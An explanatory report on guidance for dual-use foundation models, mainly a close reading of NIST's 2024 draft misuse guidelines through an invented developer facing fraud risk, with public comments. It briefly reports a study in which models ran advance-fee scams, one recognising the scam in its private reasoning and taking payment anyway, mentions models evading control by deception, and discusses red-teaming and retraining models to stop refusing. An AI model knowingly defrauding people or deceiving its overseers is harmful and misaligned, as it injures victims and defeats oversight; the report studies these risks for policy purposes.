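# Early standards and government guidance on the risks of dual-use foundation models

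## What these documents are and what a workable standard needs

A dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. For example, a model that can explain a laboratory method to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to make a weapon. From 2023 on, governments, standards bodies and AI companies began writing guidance on how developers should assess and reduce such risks. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and it relies on testing methods that researchers are still working out. It is an open question whether anyone knows enough about these models to write a standard that a developer can pass or fail.

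### The definition and the risk

The term "dual-use foundation model" comes from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order defines it as a model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is applicable across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

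The order gives three examples of such danger. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if safeguards block their use, for example by making it refuse to help build a weapon.

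The text does not define "high levels of performance" or specify how easy a modification has to be. For its reporting duties, the order instead used training compute, which is a rough proxy for danger but one that companies can count and different people can agree on. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, those duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

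Misuse risk covers only some of the dangers in the definition. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the risk that someone deliberately uses a model to cause harm. This excludes cases where a model evades its operators' control without any human wrongdoer. The institute was a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. The institute adopted NIST's general notion of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its size.

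NIST's definition of risk includes no formula for combining probability and severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of ten deaths. Many people would spend far more to prevent the first, and the definition provides no way to decide whether they are right.

### What the order asked for, and what NIST already had

The order gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines and best practices "with the aim of promoting consensus industry standards". NIST had to add a companion on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to its existing risk framework. It also had to write guidelines to help developers, especially those of dual-use foundation models, carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. The misuse guidelines grew out of this second task, which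 included guidelines on "assessing and managing the safety, security, and trustworthiness" of these models.

These guidelines were to be voluntary, but the order required companies developing dual-use foundation models to report to the government how their models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other dangers. NIST's choice of test methods would therefore have affected what the government learned about each model.

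The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. According to Akin's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST released the misuse guidelines as a draft and the generative AI companion in final form that day.

The companion extends the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide for any organisation that builds or uses AI. The framework's first chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), reports a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" and warns that laboratory results may differ from the risks that emerge in use. The framework also "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear. Where no law or sector guideline sets a tolerance, each organisation should define a reasonable one.

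NIST added that development and deployment should stop when a system presents unacceptable risk, including catastrophic risk, until the organisation can manage it. But without a common risk threshold, two developers could read the same test results, both follow the framework in good faith, and reach opposite decisions about release.

The companion document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), lists twelve risks, from confident falsehoods to help with CBRN weapons, and suggests actions for each. It too depends on the user's own risk tolerance. NIST included only risks with existing evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, on the grounds that the science of AI measurement and safety is immature. The profile cited recent studies in which language models gave minimal help with biological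 weapons beyond what a search engine offered.

That was a reasonable summary of the evidence on the models available at the time. But a developer planning a much stronger model needs a way to reason about dangers that no one has yet observed, and the general NIST texts did not provide one.

### Who writes these documents, and what force they have

The guidance documents that people often call "standards" differ in who controls the text and in what happens to a company that disregards it. The table uses one example of each kind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together.

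| Kind of document | Who writes it | Who may comment | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline, such as the misuse guidelines (NIST AI 800-1) | Staff of a US government agency | Anyone, during a set period | No direct penalty, though a law or contract may refer to it |
| ISO/IEC standard with requirements, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems | Experts, mostly nominees of national standards bodies | National bodies, which consult at home, and approved liaison organisations | No certificate, and perhaps no contract with a customer who asks for one |
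| ISO/IEC guidance standard, such as ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment | The same | The same | Nothing from the standard itself, which contains no requirement to fail |
| Industry issue brief, such as those of the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading AI companies | The industry body and its members | Whomever the body chooses to ask | Nothing, beyond the opinion of peers |
| Code of practice, such as the European Union's code for general-purpose AI | Independent experts whom the European Commission's AI Office appointed | Companies, researchers, civil-society groups and others who joined the drafting process | The law behind the code still binds, and a developer that does not sign must show compliance in another way |

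The two kinds of ISO/IEC standard differ in whether they use "shall", which marks a requirement, or "should", which marks a recommendation. An auditor can record a finding against a company that has not met a requirement, but not against one that has not followed a recommendation, since the company may have a good reason.

NIST's procedure is fairly light. *Publication Identifier Syntax for NIST Technical Series Publications* (Bucher, Foti and Miller, 2021) describes the practice of the agency's computer-security divisions, which other parts of NIST need not follow. A document's authors post an initial public draft for comment, usually for 30, 45 or 60 days, and review every comment. They more often go straight to a final version, but if the changes warrant another look, they issue a second public draft, typically with a shorter comment period. NIST's editorial review board approves the final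 version.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the initial draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2024 and took comments for 45 days. The second draft followed in January 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

An international standard has more gates to pass. ISO sets out six stages:

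1. Proposal. National standards bodies on the relevant committee vote for three months. A simple majority of the participating members must approve, and at least five must support the project actively and nominate experts.
2. Preparation. A working group of experts, acting as individuals and not as national delegates, writes successive working drafts until its members agree.
3. Committee. The committee's national members comment on a committee draft. ISO (2020), in a guide for delegates, calls this stage optional.
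4. Enquiry. All of ISO's member bodies have three months to comment and vote on a draft International Standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
5. Approval. The final draft goes to a two-month yes-or-no vote with the same two thresholds.
6. Publication.

The ballots at the proposal, enquiry and approval stages take eight months in total, not counting the time for writing. That is nearly all of the 270 days the executive order gave NIST.

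Commenters also have different powers in the two systems. Commenters can persuade NIST, but the agency decides what to do with their comments. In ISO, enough negative votes send the text back to the committee. Under the 2026 ISO/IEC directives, an outside organisation approved as a liaison may comment, and its comments are treated the same as a national body's, but unlike a national body it cannot vote. It must also be not-for-profit, so an AI company has to work through its national body or a trade association.

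### Six conditions for a workable standard

Safety standards in older fields tend to meet six conditions, which can serve as criteria for assessing the AI documents. No standards body has issued the list in this form. Guidance can be useful well before all six conditions hold, because developers can use it to decide what to record and researchers can use it to decide what to work on. A missing condition also doesn't show how dangerous a model is. NIST makes this point about measurement, saying that being unable to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low.

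1. Shared terms. The IEC keeps an international vocabulary of electrical terms, so that a manufacturer and a wiring inspector mean the same thing by "earth fault". AI has nothing so settled. NIST's Generative AI Profile reproduces the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model only as far as "a wide range of contexts", and so drops the part about danger. An executive order of June 2026 introduced a new category, the "covered frontier model", and its text in the Federal Register leaves the threshold for a later decision by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). By October 2026 the title of NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) used yet another term; CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.

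2. Measurements that different teams can repeat. Two food laboratories that test the same sample for salmonella by the same ISO method should get the same answer. The 2023 order wanted "repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI too. A model's score, however, can shift with the wording of the prompts, the software tools around the model and the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance, so a standard would have to fix these or at least require testers to report them.

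3. A known link from measurement to harm. Household safety switches commonly cut the power at a leakage of 30 milliamperes or less, because researchers know roughly how much current, for how long, stops a human heart. A test score for a model has no such curve behind it. Answering hard virology questions is one thing and producing a weapon another, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill that the test does not touch.

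4. An agreed level of acceptable risk. European food law sets a limit of 100 colony-forming units of listeria per gram for many ready-to-eat foods. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, points to nuclear facilities, which regulators sort into hazard categories with required safeguards for each, and objects that AI companies still decide for themselves which models are dangerous. It would have government agencies publish a common hazard scale within six months. That timetable looks optimistic unless the measurements and the link to harm are in place first, although officials could set a cautious provisional limit without them, as the order did with its compute figure.

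5. Evidence that safeguards work. Canners heat low-acid food for long enough to cut the number of botulism spores by a factor of a trillion, and they know the times and temperatures from experiment. Spores do not study the canning process and look for a way round it. People who want to misuse a model do, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute conceded that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for judging them are at an early stage. A test that a safeguard passed last month may be out of date once someone publishes a new way to defeat it.

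6. Requirements an outsider can check. A test laboratory can measure the leakage current of a kettle, compare it with the limit in the IEC standard and fail the kettle, whatever the manufacturer thinks of its own design. For AI this is the easiest condition to meet in a shallow way. A standard can require a company to keep a risk register and hold a review before each release, and an auditor can confirm both without learning whether the model is safe. Checking that would take the measurements, the link to harm, the risk level and the safeguard evidence as well.

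## The first NIST draft on misuse risk, July 2024

NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes the first draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guidelines as "voluntary best practices". The draft's remarks about the science reflect the state of knowledge in mid-2024, and a second draft has since replaced it. The first draft is still worth reading closely because it sets out step by step what a developer would have to know to manage misuse, and much of that knowledge was missing.

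### Scope and layers

The draft covers deliberate misuse that could seriously harm "public safety", which the institute uses to include national and economic security and public health. Some of these harms were already common, such as sexual images of children and faked intimate images of real people. Others, such as a new biological weapon made with a model's help, had not happened. The draft does not cover accidents, bias or false answers. It also leaves out smaller specialised models, although the institute notes that people can abuse some image generators too.

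The guidelines mainly address the initial developer, the company that trains the model, because it has the most control over the model's capabilities, safeguards and who gets access. A cloud company that runs the model for customers takes on more responsibility if it shares that control. App makers, auditors and government agencies also have roles, but the draft covers them only briefly.

The draft sets out seven objectives, which are aspirational outcomes such as measuring the risk of misuse. It gives 21 practices that can help a developer reach these objectives, and 83 recommendations for making the practices work. It also describes documentation that a developer could share with the public or with chosen parties to show what it did. A developer may replace a practice with its own if it documents the alternative in similar detail and explains why it works at least as well.

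An outsider could compare a developer's documents with the documentation lists and see what is missing. Judging the quality of the documents is harder, because the developer has to decide most of the substance itself. Suppose, for example, that a company called Marlpit plans to develop a large language model and offer it through a chat website and an API (a connection through which other companies' software can use the model). Its staff worry that the model could help people without technical skills commit online fraud. Most of the evidence on fraud below dates from 2025 and 2026, so a real developer in July 2024 would have had less evidence than Marlpit does.

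### Objective 1: anticipate potential misuse

Marlpit starts by writing threat profiles. Each profile should name a capability of concern, an actor who might use it and the malicious task they might accomplish. One profile could describe a model that writes persuasive messages and keeps up a false identity, a lone actor with no programming skills and little money, and the task of getting strangers to pay for goods that do not exist.

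It is unclear whether fraud belongs in the exercise. The institute's list of known misuse risks to consider covers weapons, automated cyberattacks and sexual images, but not fraud. A capability of concern has to threaten "serious harm to public safety", and the draft sets no threshold for "serious". A single scam hurts one household, but US victims lost more than $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025, according to FBI figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Marlpit could defend including or excluding fraud, and decides to include it.

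Developing such profiles seriously takes a lot of work. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers three crimes (romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft) and three kinds of criminal, from a lone actor with few technical skills to an organised group. It splits each crime into six stages, from planning to evading detection and scaling up, and law enforcement and policy experts checked the scenarios. Marlpit's single profile would satisfy the draft's wording with far less work. Under the draft, developers should document how they judged that their profiles had adequate coverage, but the draft includes no test of adequacy.

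Marlpit should then assess the impact of each profile by estimating how much the model would increase the scale of fraud, cut its cost or make it more effective, compared with other tools the same criminals could use. It should also estimate how often people would try to use the model for fraud, and consider defences outside the model, such as a bank delaying suspicious payments.

The draft contains no method for any of these estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) later provided one. It breaks the risk of a type of cyberattack into four factors: the number of actors, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm it does. It first estimates each factor for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how evidence such as a benchmark score should change the estimates.

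Marlpit could borrow that structure for fraud, but it would struggle to fill it in. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports the FBI's first count of AI-related scams, with 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses during 2025, about 5% of the fraud total. That is probably too low, because victims often cannot tell whether a scammer used AI. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), researchers interviewed 34 insiders of romance-baiting operations from late 2024 into 2025, and all of them mentioned using AI in daily work. But they worked for syndicates that rely heavily on coerced labour, whereas Marlpit's profile is about a lone amateur. With this evidence, two careful teams could easily produce impact estimates that differ tenfold.

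The last practice under this objective is to forecast the model's capabilities before building it. Marlpit should find similar models that someone has already measured, estimate how its own will compare and state how uncertain the estimate is. If the estimated range includes significant risk, Marlpit should consider measuring capabilities at intervals during development. The documentation includes both the forecast and the later measurements, which is one of the draft's better ideas because it lets readers see how accurate the developer's past forecasts were.

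### Objective 2: plan to manage the risk

The draft's most consequential recommendation, in Practice 2.1, is to "define a risk threshold for each identified threat profile". The developer would base the threshold on its impact assessment and weigh the model's benefits against the risk.

The institute cites one paper here, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Under its template, which fits Marlpit's case, a system may raise the chance of cybercriminals doing a given amount of economic damage (X) by at most a given number of percentage points (Y). Marlpit might guess at what society would tolerate for both numbers and write that its model must not raise by more than five percentage points the chance that lone fraudsters cause an extra $100 million of losses in a year.

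Older industries have official limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. For AI, Koessler and colleagues considered risk estimates "still highly unreliable" in 2024. They therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The NIST draft includes risk thresholds but not the advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds, so a developer that followed it literally would base its decisions on risk estimates, which are less reliable than measures of capability.

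The institute also recommends refining thresholds continuously, for example when a model's expected benefits increase. That is reasonable in principle, but Marlpit could then raise its limit after seeing a bad test result and a good sales forecast. The documentation for this practice includes only the thresholds, not the reasons for them or any earlier versions, so an outsider might never learn that the limit had moved.

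Under Practice 2.2, Marlpit would write a roadmap with goals and dates for its security and safeguards. It would also plan how to change its plans if the risk became unacceptable before these protections were ready. The draft does not specify what level of security or standard of safeguards the goals should meet.

### Objective 3: manage the risk of theft

A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Mai and colleagues tested two openly available models that people had retrained this way. When asked for help with fraud, these two models gave responses that reached at least the level of ready-to-use material 22.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% across all fourteen models in the study.

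Marlpit should assess the risk of theft for each actor or threat profile, considering the actor's resources and sophistication. Assessing one profile at a time can miss cases where one actor steals the weights and another uses them. For example, the risk from an amateur fraudster looks small because they are very unlikely to break into an AI company, but they could download the weights if a skilled group stole them and posted them online.

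The draft's most strongly worded recommendation is in practice 3.2 and is not qualified by "consider". Before developing a model with greater capabilities of concern, the developer should combine the estimated capabilities with the probability of theft, and then "Adjust or halt further development until the risk of model theft is adequately managed" and within the developer's own thresholds.

The draft does not explain how to combine the two quantities, and knowing what a model can do does not establish how much harm it would cause. Marlpit can simplify the problem by assuming that a theft would certainly lead to the extra $100 million of losses, which would not occur otherwise. The added risk then equals the chance of theft. If that chance is 3% a year, Marlpit stays under its five-point threshold and continues, but at 8% it has to change its plans or stop. Penetration tests, in which hired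 experts try to break in, would expose particular weaknesses, but Marlpit could hardly use them to distinguish a 3% chance from an 8% one.

The remaining recommendations are to protect against the copying of large amounts of data, limit which employees can access the weights, and increase protection as the risk rises. Marlpit would summarise its security measures and the evidence it used to assess the risk of theft.

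### Objective 4: measure the risk

Marlpit should measure the capability of concern directly or find a substitute that supports a reliable inference. It may compare the new model with a proxy model, which is an existing model whose risks are already known, and use the proxy's results if the two perform similarly on a broad range of tests. It may also give the new model a safer task that resembles the dangerous one. It may start with cheap automated tests if it moves to more precise ones when the results are inconclusive or worrying. It should also allow for attackers who work harder than its testers did to draw out the model's capabilities.

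Marlpit cannot defraud real people as an experiment, so it needs a substitute task. Two published evaluations show how much the results depend on the task chosen. Mai and colleagues asked fourteen models for help with fraud in sequences of twelve prompts and graded the answers. The models refused or gave only generic information in 88.5% of cases, and the researchers concluded that models provided little practical help unless someone made an extensive effort to get round their safeguards. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten models play the seller in a common scam that offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. She gave them an ordinary instruction and did not try to get round their safeguards. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61%), at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

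These results are compatible. Squire tested newer models, and tested whether a model would run a scam itself, while the British team tested whether it would inform a human criminal. The same model also played both scammer and buyer in her test, so the 61% does not estimate how many real people would pay. But either evaluation could meet the draft's recommendations for a substitute task. Marlpit would probably report a low risk if it chose the first and a high risk if it chose the second.

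The British study also lacked a measured baseline of what people can find with an ordinary search engine and relied on experts' judgement instead. This gap matters for Marlpit because the impact assessment under objective 1 depends on comparison with such a baseline.

Documentation is most detailed here. Marlpit would list its evaluation tasks, describe each method in enough detail to reproduce it, and explain how the tasks relate to the capability of concern. For fraud, this creates a further problem because a detailed set of test prompts could also serve as a manual for committing it. Squire released her prompts and code, while Mai and colleagues share theirs only with verified researchers.

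Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming. To justify concluding that an actor is unlikely to succeed in misusing the model, a developer should verify that an adequately resourced red team has tried and failed under realistic conditions. The developer should rely on "red teams comprised of external experts that are meaningfully independent" of it and have no incentives that conflict with the goal of the red-teaming. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. If the team has less time or skill than the attackers, the developer should account for the gap, possibly by making the team's task easier. The developer should also state how long the results will remain valid.

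These are demanding conditions, but the draft does not specify how many people or hours make a team "adequately resourced", or whether a firm that Marlpit pays is "meaningfully independent". In the fraud case, any one amateur is less skilled than a professional red team, but there are thousands of amateurs, and they can share whatever works. If the team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If fraudsters then make 100,000 similar attempts, up to about 1,000 could succeed. The draft does not specify how many failed attempts are enough.

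### Objective 5: deploy only when the risk is managed

At minimum, misuse risk should be within a developer's own tolerance before the developer widens access to a model. Marlpit compares four options, each giving a criminal more freedom than the one before: offering a chat website, offering an API, letting customers retrain the model, and publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, Marlpit can no longer withdraw the model or watch how people use it.

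Marlpit then picks safeguards in proportion to the risk. An appendix lists examples, including removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking suspicious requests, releasing the model gradually and, if nothing else is enough, not developing it at all. Marlpit should have reliable evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it.

Squire's results show that how often a model refuses is not enough evidence on its own, because it would make Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look much more alike than they were. Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only 7 of 120 conversations, but in 88 it agreed that the buyer need not pay until delivery, which kept the money safe. Sonnet 5.5 neither refused nor warned in any of its 120 conversations. In 65 of them, its private reasoning showed that it had recognised the possible scam, but it took the payment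 anyway.

Under Practice 5.3, Marlpit should have a process for deciding whether to go ahead, change the plan, delay or cancel. The draft adds "Consider leaving a margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the organisation's tolerance, with a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain. The margin is there because, after release, criminals will keep learning how to get more out of the model and defeat its safeguards.

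"Consider" is much weaker than the wording on theft, because a developer that thought about a margin and left none would have followed the recommendation. Suppose Marlpit's best estimate is a rise of four points against its limit of five. The draft does not say whether one point of margin is enough, or what to do if the experts' estimates ranged from one point to fifteen, in which case the average could be within the limit even though the highest estimate was far above it. Marlpit would record in its file why it concluded that the risk was within its thresholds.

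### Objectives 6 and 7: respond and be transparent

After release, Marlpit should monitor its website and API for misuse while protecting users' privacy. The institute suggests using cheap automated filters first and having people review what they flag, where appropriate. Fraud is hard to detect this way because a scammer's message about free furniture looks like an honest one, and the payment happens on another company's service. If one conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations will send reviewers about a hundred honest conversations for every fraud it could catch. The draft recommends continually testing such systems but sets no target rates for detection or false alarms.

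Marlpit also needs an incident plan that assigns responsibilities and perhaps includes drills. It should protect employees who report problems, promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith and follow its disclosure policy, and pay rewards for the flaws they find. These recommendations require little new science, and an outsider could verify most of them by reading the company's policies.

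For objective 7, Marlpit would publish regular reports on its evaluations, safeguards, relevant training data and internal decision-making, leaving out details that would help criminals. It should also disclose its risk management practices to people independent of development who can hold it to account, for example by making deficiencies public. The draft names no body for this role. Marlpit should also define for itself which events to report, then report verified misuse to incident databases. If it counts only cases with a confirmed victim, it may report almost nothing, because it rarely sees what happens to the victim's money.

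### The seven difficulties in the draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute acknowledged many of these gaps. The draft lists seven scientific and methodological difficulties before its objectives. The table matches each difficulty to the condition for a workable standard that it affects most, although several could fit under two conditions.

| Difficulty, as the institute saw it in 2024 | Condition | Connection |
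|---|---|---|
| Models apply to many domains, including some that the developer never considered | Repeatable measurements | Developers who think of different misuses will run different tests |
| Performance on one task may be poor evidence about another | Link from measurement to harm | A cheap benchmark may suggest a danger that realistic tests do not confirm |
| It is hard to predict how scale will affect performance | Link from measurement to harm | Data, computing power and size are countable, but their relation to a given risk is uncertain |
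| The relation between a capability and actual harm is often unclear | Link from measurement to harm | An attack may also need equipment or distribution, and other defences may stop it |
| Methods for evaluating safeguards are at an early stage | Evidence that safeguards work | Few techniques show whether a safeguard is adequate in real conditions |
| Evaluation may need scarce and closely guarded expertise | Requirements an outsider can check | An auditor without that expertise cannot judge the developer's assessment |
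| It is hard to imitate attackers accurately | Repeatable measurements | Results depend on the testers' time, skill and equipment |

The list doesn't cover the other two conditions, shared terms and an agreed level of acceptable risk, though both cause trouble for Marlpit from the start. The glossary defines ten terms, but "threat profile", "risk threshold" and "safeguard" are not among them. The acceptable level of risk may be missing because it is partly a political question and the list is about science. But NIST wrote in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), released the same day, that more foundational work was needed on how organisations can best determine and apply their risk tolerances.

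The plan also helps explain why the misuse draft consists of procedures. NIST considered process guidance especially important while there were no metrics to support performance-based standards. It judged that red-teaming protocols and measures of how well safeguards work might need more research before standardisation, and it warned that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent. By that reasoning, it was better in July 2024 to leave blanks in the guideline than to fill them with invented numbers.

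Some of the difficulties have since eased in some fields. For example, imitating a fraudster is now cheap; Squire ran both sides of all 1,200 conversations for at most $18. That does little to help with testing for biological weapons risks, where a realistic test might mean making something dangerous. The U.S. AI Safety Institute kept a reworded list of seven difficulties in its January 2025 draft.

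NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) listed five optional questions, the first about practical challenges to meeting the draft's objectives. It also invited readers to point out where more empirical evidence was needed. The institute would not accept confidential material, so companies could submit unpublished test results only if they were willing to let competitors see them.

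## What commenters said about the first draft

Comments on the draft closed on 9 September 2024. Werner (2024) reports in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that NIST took account of feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. There may have been fewer letters than experts, because several experts can sign one letter. At least 19 submissions are public, in full or in summary. Five come from industry groups and open-source organisations, four from think tanks that mostly prefer light regulation, four from groups that work on severe risks from AI, three from university researchers, and three from civil-liberties and progressive groups.

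Some commenters argued that nobody yet knows how to do what a practice describes. Others argued that a practice would cost too much, or that someone other than the developer should carry it out. The first objection bears directly on whether the field is ready for a standard. The others may matter just as much to a company, but NIST could address them by changing who does the work, without any new science.

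### Risk thresholds

Under the draft, each developer sets its own limit on misuse risk and releases a model only when the risk is within that limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very capable AI, proposed stricter limits with numerical thresholds. For example, a developer could promise not to deploy a model in a way that has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing over 1,000 deaths. MIRI wrote that qualified third parties would ideally set or approve the numbers, but that there are no good methods for determining whether a model has crossed such a threshold.

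A developer would need about 3,000 comparable releases without a disaster to show from experience alone that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000, by the same rule of thumb that applies to failed red-team attempts. No developer has that record, so developers have to argue from indirect evidence. MIRI therefore recommended a safety case for the most severe risks. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and independent assessors would review it. MIRI also worried that companies would use weak arguments to claim they were within their limits, and that such arguments would become normal practice.

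Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, wanted NIST to follow Koessler and colleagues' advice to base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds. They also noted that the draft seems to use "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" interchangeably, without defining either term.

Schuett and colleagues wrote that there are no best practices for setting capability thresholds either. They wrote that most developers use a rather unstructured process that combines threat profiles, risk thresholds and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model. It is also unclear what a test result implies. A model may score well on questions about weapons of mass destruction because it memorised the answers, and even a model with real knowledge may not help a user who cannot draw it out or apply it. A capability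 threshold is easier to check than a risk threshold, but someone still has to justify where it is set.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which has nearly 400 member companies, agreed that measurement is weak but drew a very different conclusion from MIRI. SIIA wrote that the limits of measurement affect whether an organisation can develop a risk tolerance at all, and wanted NIST to fit the practices to what is technically feasible. MIRI concluded that it may be inappropriate to release a powerful model widely while its capabilities are so uncertain. They disagree mainly about whether the developer or the public should bear the uncertainty, and better measurement would narrow that disagreement but not end it.

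### The "aspirational" label

SIIA proposed that NIST provide technical guidance on each practice. Where no guidance exists, NIST would call the practice "aspirational" and say what guidance might follow. The draft already describes its seven objectives as aspirational, but SIIA wanted the label on the practices under them, which readers could otherwise mistake for things companies know how to do.

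Part of the reason was that lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes. SIIA gave Colorado's AI law as an example. A voluntary practice could therefore become compulsory even if nobody knew how to carry it out.

MIRI wanted nearly the same edit for a different reason. It found the draft's language too optimistic and feared that evaluations would create a false sense of security, so it wanted NIST to state which practices are not yet feasible or reliable. The trade group was worried about regulation and MIRI about catastrophe, so their agreement suggests the criticism has merit.

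The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, objected that the draft presumes safety protocols "that do not yet exist" and wanted NIST to recommend research to develop them. Schuett and colleagues saw the same gap but wanted NIST to give more detail, at least as suggestions, on who should estimate risk, whether the estimates should be numerical, and how to combine several people's estimates.

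Labeling practices "aspirational" seems better than removing them. Marlpit, the invented developer with the fraud problem, could learn something by estimating its model's effect on fraud and recording its reasoning, even if nobody can confirm the estimate. Researchers could later use such records to develop a method. But companies might skip every practice labeled aspirational. NIST would also have had to decide whether a method exists for each practice. There is clearly a method for paying outsiders for the flaws they find, but there is none for showing that a red team was good enough for its failure to be reassuring. The resulting list would have been a useful record of what the field could do in 2024.

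The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the draft gave no specific instructions for conducting red-team tests, even though the executive order had called for guidelines on them. It also asked why the draft did not use established standards such as ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management.

### Existing tools as the baseline

Many commenters wanted NIST to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. The draft's practice on impact assessment already includes this comparison but doesn't use the term. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) quoted the passage and invited NIST to say whether it meant marginal risk.

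Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from a technology policy think tank, argued that the draft ignores marginal risk and mentions weighing benefits only once, in a footnote on the last page. The claim about benefits is wrong, because the draft also has developers weigh them when setting risk thresholds. Jung's criticism of the deployment practices is stronger, since they focus on how each kind of access could increase misuse and not on how it could help researchers or small companies.

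Much of the support for marginal risk comes from one report on openly released models, which used the idea. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published it four days after the draft appeared. SIIA, the AI Alliance and Jung all quote the same sentence, a warning against restrictions on open models that are "unduly stricter" than those on comparable alternatives. The Chamber and the Frontier Model Forum also cite the report.

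These commenters differ on what AI should be compared with. The Frontier Model Forum gives a search engine as an example. The Chamber wanted to compare AI with "human legacy systems". Princeton CITP (2024), a group of researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, would count both older technology and models that companies have already released.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a model passes. Suppose five companies release models in turn, each slightly more capable than the last, and each model adds four percentage points to the chance that lone fraudsters cause an extra $100 million of losses in a year. Marlpit releases the fifth model and has a limit of five points. Its model passes when compared with the models already on the market, but fails when compared with a world that has only search engines, because the total increase is then 20 points. Marlpit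 could fairly reply that fraudsters would still have the other four models if it withheld its own. But each of the five companies could make a similar argument, and then no company's limit would prevent the 20-point rise.

Marginal risk is hard to estimate whichever baseline a developer picks. The Princeton researchers wanted release decisions to focus on it, but they also recommended developing frameworks for quantifying it. They noted that attackers can strengthen an old model with specialised tools or more computing power, perhaps by as much as a new generation of models would. If so, the baseline can change even when nobody releases anything. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) preferred regulation that addresses only harms already observed, and recommended the NTIA's approach as second best. It quoted the NTIA's warning that the relevant risks are "difficult to assess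 based on current evidence".

### Openly released models

In *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*, Ball (2024) judged that nine of the 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix are fully incompatible with open-source AI and that one seems to advise against open release altogether. The other four apply to training before release, so any developer could use them. The draft's practices on theft also don't suit open-source AI, because once a company gives its weights away, nobody needs to steal them.

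These objections do not depend on uncertain science. As the AI Alliance noted, several practices require control that a developer gives up by publishing the weights. It is an open question whether the developer should take other precautions or, if the danger is great enough, keep the model closed.

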